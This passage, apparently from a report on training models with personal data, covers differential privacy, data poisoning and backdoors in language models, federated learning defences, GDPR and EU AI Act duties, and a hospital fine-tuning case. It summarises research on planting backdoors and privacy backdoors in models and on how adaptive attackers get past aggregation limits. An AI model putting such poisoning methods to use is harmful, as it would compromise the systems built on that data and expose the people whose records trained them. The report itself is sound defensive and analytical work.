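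The method recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text models, including nearly complete sentences. The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, but someone who can only send queries can use a related backdoor to tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data. Feng and Tramèr tested the attack only on fine-tuning that retrains all the parameters, not on LoRA. The tampering also lowered the models' accuracy. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with base models to make membership inference easier, and needed only query access.

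### Does differential privacy also stop poisoning?

Differential privacy still protects honest people when the dataset contains poisoned examples. Its definition compares any two datasets that differ by one record, and both can contain the same poisoned examples, so an attacker who adds poison can't raise the leakage of someone else's record above the limit set by ε.

However, poisoning and tampering can push the leakage close to the theoretical maximum, as happened when Feng and Tramèr trained backdoored image models with DP-SGD. The previous audits of fine-tuned models gave reassuring results at ε = 8, but they used a base model that had not been tampered with. A bank that downloads a model from a supplier it doesn't trust should rely only on the guarantee, which is weak at ε = 8.

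Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their claim that their attack gets around differential privacy. DP-SGD stopped the model from producing the secret number, so they scored candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rose around each one. The true number ranked first only in models trained with so little noise that ε was infinite. At ε = 10, it scored below the average candidate. They have stronger evidence that differential privacy makes the model perform worse, since its loss was 4.8 at ε = 10, compared with about 0.7 with almost no noise.

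Differential privacy limits how much one poisoned record can change the model's behaviour, but an attacker usually plants many. Under a rule called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, as with the repeated texts in VaultGemma's training data. The factor e^ε in the definition becomes e^(kε), and δ grows too.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to prove how many records an attacker must change to achieve a given goal. Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour the attacker wants. With ε = 2, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, two to 55% and three to 99.8%. With the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, the exponent is 500 and e^500 has 218 digits, so the guarantee sets no useful limit. If ε is lowered to 0.1, ten poisoned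 records can raise the 1% to at most 2.7%, but 250 records still make the limit useless.

DP-SGD can stop far more poisoning in practice than it guarantees. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 67,349 short texts to classify them as positive or negative. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned records | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
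|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The backdoor almost never worked, although the guarantee for 67 records is too weak to be useful even at ε = 1. This is probably because the noise can mask the combined effect of a few dozen clipped records, but not of thousands that all push the model in the same direction. Setting ε to 8 protected almost as well as setting it to 1 and reduced accuracy much less (by at most 2 percentage points, compared with up to 7.6).

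Other experiments are less encouraging. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which tested subtly altered photographs, found that reducing the attack's success rate to below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20%. Noise probably does less harm when fine-tuning a capable pretrained model than when training an image classifier from scratch. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews earlier work with mixed results, including a claim by Jagielski and Oprea that differential privacy alone does not defend against poisoning.

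Clipping may provide much of DP-SGD's protection against poisoning. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that a low clipping limit sharply reduced the success of attacks that use a single poisoned example. When Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss of each example without adding noise, their attack on chosen pictures became much weaker. The cap did nothing against an attacker who supplied half of the training data and mislabelled all of it to expose everyone else's data. A bank that already uses DP-SGD for privacy gets some protection against small amounts of poisoned data, but it shouldn't rely on that protection against a supplier who provides thousands of records.

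### Screening data that nobody is allowed to see

Screening training data for poison requires inspecting it, and some privacy measures prevent that. This happens when several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. DP-SGD doesn't prevent inspection, because it protects records from people who use the finished model. A bank using it can still read its own loan files before training on them.

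In the example of the three banks that hid their updates of 4, 7 and 1 with random numbers, bank C could send 1,000 instead of 1 and its masked value would still look random. The coordinator would see a total of 1,011 but couldn't tell which bank caused it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop harmful updates.

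Local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, is also vulnerable to poisoning. According to *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a small share of malicious users can manipulate the results, and detecting them isn't always possible.

The usual compromise is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bank C could prove that its update is no larger than 10 without disclosing it, so it could raise the total from 12 to at most 21. But *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) found that one malicious participant who adapts to such a limit can defeat it whenever the limit is loose enough for normal training to work. A more robust rule, based on medians, withstood one malicious participant out of 20 but not two. According to *VFEFL* (2025), existing rules are either too weak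 against adaptive attackers or too complicated for participants to prove quickly that they have followed them.

Several newer designs try to make better checks affordable:

- *ByzSFL* (2025) splits the coordinator's work between two servers and uses proofs that the updates were weighted correctly. It reports a hundredfold speedup over earlier methods.
- *SLVR* (2025) tests each participant's model on other participants' data inside an encrypted computation, and also limits the size of its update.
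- *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the coordinator compare the directions of the updates, drop those that don't fit, and prove that it followed the rule. The proof doesn't reveal the updates or how many it dropped. Accuracy fell only slightly under several poisoning attacks.

The evidence for these designs comes from their developers' own tests. Simple limits on size also looked useful until someone designed an attack to evade them. An accuracy check may miss a backdoor.

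Even a perfect proof that a participant followed the training procedure would not show that it had chosen its data honestly. Tramèr and colleagues make this point about secure multiparty computation, in which organisations jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs. A participant can follow every step correctly and still choose its data so that the finished model leaks the other participants' records. The banks could agree on a screening program and run it on everyone's records inside confidential computing hardware, so that no person sees them. That would resolve the conflict over access, but the program would catch only the poison its filters can recognise.

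## What companies must decide, document and pay for

A company that trains on people's records needs to know what to do when one of those people asks for deletion, when a supplier loses a copy of the data, or when a regulator asks what the model has retained. The answer depends partly on whether a trained model itself contains personal data, which is a disputed legal question.

### Does a model contain personal data?

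In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, the company needs a legal basis for keeping and using them, and the people described have rights over them, often including a right to deletion. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance that anyone could get that data out of it is "insignificant", either directly from the weights or through queries, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, against all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board sets no numerical threshold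 and leaves national authorities to decide case by case. They may demand more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. A model designed to reproduce a person's data, such as a copy of their voice, can never be anonymous.

The burden of proof is on the company. The Board tells authorities to examine where the training data came from, how the company filtered it, whether training used differential privacy, and which attacks the company tested and with what results. A company that can't show effective measures may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has extracted any data. The Board also notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

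Stout (2026) makes the opposing case in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank. He argues that a language model holds probabilities, not stored records, and that it rarely reproduces text word for word, mostly when that text was repeated in the training data. Much of what looks like leaked personal data, he says, is a plausible guess or came from a web search or the user's own prompt. He therefore wants the law to regulate a model's outputs, not its weights, which is how he reads US privacy law. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view in a 2024 discussion paper, which argued that large language models don't store personal data.

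Stout is right that a made-up address is not a leak, and the low extraction rates for personal data from pretraining support his argument. But some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He divides the 604 confirmed extractions from GPT-2 by all 600,000 samples to get a rate of about 0.1%, although the researchers checked only 1,800 samples. He also lists phone numbers among the highly predictable strings that models memorise most easily, although only their format is predictable.

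Stout relies on averages, while the Board asks about each individual. If 0.1% of 50,000 patient notes could be extracted, most people would call that rare, but 50 notes would be exposed and the model would fail the Board's test. Averages seem a reasonable guide for a chatbot trained on the whole web, but the Board's test is better for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand people's medical or financial records.

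The answer determines how far a deletion request reaches. On Stout's view, a company would delete the person's files and stop the model from revealing their details, but could keep the model. On the Board's view, it could keep the model only if it could show that the model was anonymous. Otherwise the request may extend to the weights, and approximate unlearning would be poor evidence that the data had been removed. A company that can cheaply repeat its fine-tuning without the person's record doesn't need to resolve this disagreement.

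The GDPR may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reports that a package of amendments was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, after disagreement about its content delayed a vote.

### Models built on unlawfully obtained data

A company can also get into trouble for how it obtained the data, whatever the model retained. The Board distinguishes three situations in the EU:

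- If the developer trained on data unlawfully, the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority decides case by case whether that use is unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, the authority should consider whether it checked the model's origins properly. That includes the source of the data and any ruling against the developer by a court or regulator.
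- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

The second situation matters to anyone who builds on someone else's base model. Riskier planned uses require a more thorough check, so a hospital would have to do more than a company that sorts its own invoices.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models without having to show that the models had leaked anything. In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled charges that it had misled users about face recognition. It had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with their photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

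Stout argues that the FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't cover a model's weights alone, because the weights injure nobody until they produce a harmful output. The two settlements don't contradict this, since they penalized the companies for how they had collected and used the data. But they show that a US company can lose a model without any finding about what the weights contain. A good provenance record limits the damage, because the company then needs to retrain only the affected models.

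### US rules for health and financial records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the "business associates" that handle patient information for them. Stout says it generally doesn't apply to a developer outside this group whose web data includes health information. Hospitals are covered, and HIPAA requires them to have a written contract with any supplier that receives notes that identify patients.

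HIPAA no longer applies to the notes if the hospital de-identifies them first. It can do this by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what remains, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Using an expert is harder but suits free text better, because a note can identify a patient without containing any of the listed identifiers.

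Banks have similar duties under the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which limits how they share customers' financial information and requires them to safeguard it. Stout accepts that both laws can apply when a hospital or bank uses a language model and protected information leaks. The dispute over weights therefore matters less to hospitals and banks than to the developer of a general chatbot.

### The EU AI Act's security duties

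The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to protect their training data, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies depend on were not ready.

| System | Example | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
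| Products covered by Annex I | Many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by those dates | An older credit scoring model | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | A benefits agency's eligibility model | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 10 requires providers to keep track of where training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, and to look for biases. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no threshold for attack success rates or for epsilon, so a lot will depend on the standards.

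The 2026 changes also affect how companies deal with suppliers. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model or other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is open.

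Another change lets some products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This could save a bank some duplicate paperwork, but it won't help with medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover.

### Ten steps from the NSA and its partners

Official security guidance is more specific than the law. The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Drift, which can happen without an attacker, means that the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for example because a laboratory starts reporting results in different units.

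The table lists the guidance's ten steps alongside the attacks covered in earlier sections.

| Step | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Bad suppliers; tracing poison after its discovery | Manipulated data from a trusted source |
| 2. Verify data with hashes | Swapped or altered files | Data that was malicious when the publisher hashed it |
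| 3. Sign datasets and every revision | Changes by anyone without a key | A dishonest signer or a stolen key |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves | Snooping by whoever runs the machine | Leaks through the approved program |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Staff and suppliers seeing more than they need | Thieves with valid credentials |
| 6. Encrypt data | Stolen disks, eavesdropping | Thieves with valid credentials |
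| 7. Store data on certified devices | Weak or badly built encryption | Extraction through the finished model |
| 8. Use privacy techniques such as masking, differential privacy and federated learning | Extraction and membership inference | Missed identifiers; a large epsilon |
| 9. Erase old drives securely | Recovery of deleted files | Anything the model has memorised |
| 10. Keep reassessing the risks | Measures that have gone out of date | Attacks that nobody has thought to test |

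The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, notes that these practices are not specific to AI. They would have helped in most of the breaches described earlier, in which thieves used stolen keys to take ordinary files. But only the eighth step limits what a model memorises, and none of the ten would reliably detect a backdoor.

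In step 5, the NSA and its partners recommend giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By the same reasoning, a company should protect a model fine-tuned on confidential records as carefully as it protects the records.

Beyond the ten steps, the guidance recommends filtering out anomalies, removing duplicates and combining several models. It also suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The agencies say organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it. They acknowledge that filtering at this scale has limits, calling it "a best-effort endeavor".

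Two pieces of the agencies' advice have not held up well. The first is to add clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents worked about equally well however much clean data surrounded them. The second is to treat slow changes in performance as probable drift and sudden ones as a probable attack, but a well-hidden backdoor causes neither kind of change.

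Later guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), updated in March 2026 and issued with the NSA and six other agencies, fills some of the gaps. The agencies tell organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it, to load models only from file formats that can't run code, and to ask suppliers for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components and data sources. Their statement that anonymisation and differential privacy "do not prevent data extraction attacks" is too broad, since differential privacy with a small epsilon strictly limits such attacks.

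### Why the advice is hard to follow

Most companies cannot trace their data as the guidance recommends, because they start from a base model whose developer has published little about its training data. The NSA and its partners suggest asking developers to certify that their data contains nothing *known* to be compromised, but a developer could honestly certify this without checking the data thoroughly. A company could instead choose a model with public training data, but the model would probably be worse, and few customers could check trillions of tokens.

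Under the AI Act, a hospital that has a high-risk system built for it and uses it under its own name will also usually count as the provider, with all the duties that involves. If the hospital turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly said that its system may not be changed in this way. A buyer should therefore check the licence for such a restriction before paying for anything.

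Companies often can't see what has happened to their data once a supplier has it, as Notion and Uber found after the Fireworks breach. There seem to be no good figures on how common such incidents are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks, but doesn't say who ran it, how many organisations took part or what counted as a leak. A security vendor may have run it, and vendors have an interest in high numbers. The Centre also says that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name a victim.

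### A hospital group with 50,000 patient notes

Suppose a hospital group in the EU has 50,000 notes on 10,000 patients and wants a model that drafts discharge letters. A supplier offers to fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The group should first ask what the model needs to learn, because it can look up facts about patients instead of learning them in training. When a doctor requests a letter, a retrieval system finds the patient's notes and gives the model only those the doctor is allowed to open. Once the hospital deletes a note, the system can no longer use it. The group has to pay for the search system, for longer prompts and for keeping thousands of staff permissions up to date. A wrong permission would still expose a real note in full, and a planted document could mislead the model. The notes would also pass through the machines of whoever runs the model.

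If the group wants the model to learn its house style, staff could write a few hundred letters about invented patients. This would take some weeks and expose no real patients. The GDPR allows a company to use only the personal data it needs, so a group that had never tried the alternative would struggle to explain why it needed 50,000 real notes. Retrieval with some invented examples is probably the right choice for most hospitals.

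If a trial shows that the letters are clearly worse without the real notes, the next job is to remove whatever the model doesn't need from those notes. If each of the 50,000 notes contains eight names, dates or numbers that identify someone, there are 400,000 to find, and software that catches 99.5% of them misses 2,000. A person who checked a note every two minutes would need almost 1,700 hours, about a working year, to read all the notes. The group could instead check a sample of 2,000 notes in about 67 hours to estimate roughly how much the software misses. It should also remove repeated passages, because doctors often copy old notes into new ones. Some patients will still be identifiable because they have a rare disease and live in a small town.

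### Setting the privacy budget

The privacy budget is the epsilon that the group is willing to accept. It should cover everything about one person, as with the bank's customers. If the group set ε = 2 for each note, the total for a chronically ill patient with 20 notes would be 40, which is no protection. With ε = 2 for each patient, an attack could identify at most 7.4% of the patients in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%.

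The main drawback is lower quality. With only 10,000 records, the noise may wipe out much of what the model would have learned, and rare conditions will be affected most. The model can still get medical facts from the patient's notes through retrieval, so it mainly has to learn style and structure. The group should do its practice runs on invented notes rather than try dozens of settings on the real ones, because each real run that influences the final choice adds to the privacy loss. If the privately trained model then writes no better than the original, the group should drop the project. It will have spent some money without losing any data.

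### Supplier terms

The GDPR requires a contract with a supplier that processes the notes on the group's behalf. The contract should at least answer these questions:

- Who may open the notes, and on whose machines?
- May the supplier use the notes, or the finished weights, for other customers?
- When does the supplier delete its copies, including backups and test versions of the model?
- How soon must it report a suspected break-in?
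- Where did the base model come from, and has anyone altered it since its publication?

Negotiating these terms takes lawyers' time and may rule out the cheapest suppliers. A contract can make the supplier pay for a leak, though it can't prevent a break-in or recover the leaked notes.

A safer arrangement is for the supplier's staff to work inside the group's own systems, so that the notes never leave. Training would need little computing. If a note averages 500 tokens, three passes over 50,000 notes make 75 million tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in total, which one modern data centre GPU can do in roughly two and a half hours. Differential privacy might make this several times longer, but it would still take days at most. The group would need people who can run such a system securely, and they cost far more than the GPU. It would also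 still depend on the developer of the base model.

### Testing before release

Before training, the group should set aside 1,000 randomly chosen patients for comparison, which leaves a tenth of its data out of training. After training, it can run the extraction and membership inference tests described earlier on both these patients and the ones whose data it used.

Testing only a sample of the training notes can miss leaks. If the supplier tries to extract 1,000 of the 45,000 notes and gets none, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 135 notes. Testing all 45,000 takes little extra computing and removes this uncertainty, though only for the attacks tried. The group should write down in advance what result would stop the release, because a hospital that has already paid for a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

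The tests should also cover manipulation. The group can scan the base model for backdoors and compare its hash with the developer's, but neither check would catch everything. A hidden backdoor could do less if the drafting tool is cut off from the internet and a doctor reads each letter before it goes out. The doctor's time is probably the system's largest running cost, and tired doctors will miss some errors.

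Keeping the model internal helps with legal compliance as well as security. The Board lets authorities consider who can access a model, so a tool that only logged-in staff can use is more likely to pass the Board's test than one on a public website. The group would need to keep its test results, its threat model and its reasons for choosing epsilon, since an authority can ask for all of them.

### If something leaks

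The response depends on what leaked. If a thief has copied the notes from the supplier, the group has to revoke the supplier's keys, preserve the logs and work out whose notes were stolen. Changing the model won't protect those patients. Under the GDPR, the group must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Under HIPAA, a US hospital has up to 60 days to tell patients. A supplier's early reports can be wrong, as they were at Fireworks, so the group should base its response on everything the intruder could have reached.

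If the model has put one patient's details into another patient's letter, the group can switch it off and go back to the original model with retrieval, as long as it has kept that version working. It then needs to find out whether the details came from the weights or from a retrieval error, because the two look the same to the doctor who reports the problem. If they came from the weights, the group can remove the patient's notes and repeat the whole fine-tuning, which takes hours of computing and a new round of tests. Retraining the base model on 15 trillion tokens would take 200,000 times as much computation, and the hospital doesn't have the data.

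Stolen weights are the hardest case. The thief can query them without limit, leave no trace, and try new attacks as they are developed. The group can't recall the weights, and retraining its own copy doesn't change the stolen one. The only protection patients still have comes from the notes the group left out, the identifiers it removed and the epsilon it chose before training.
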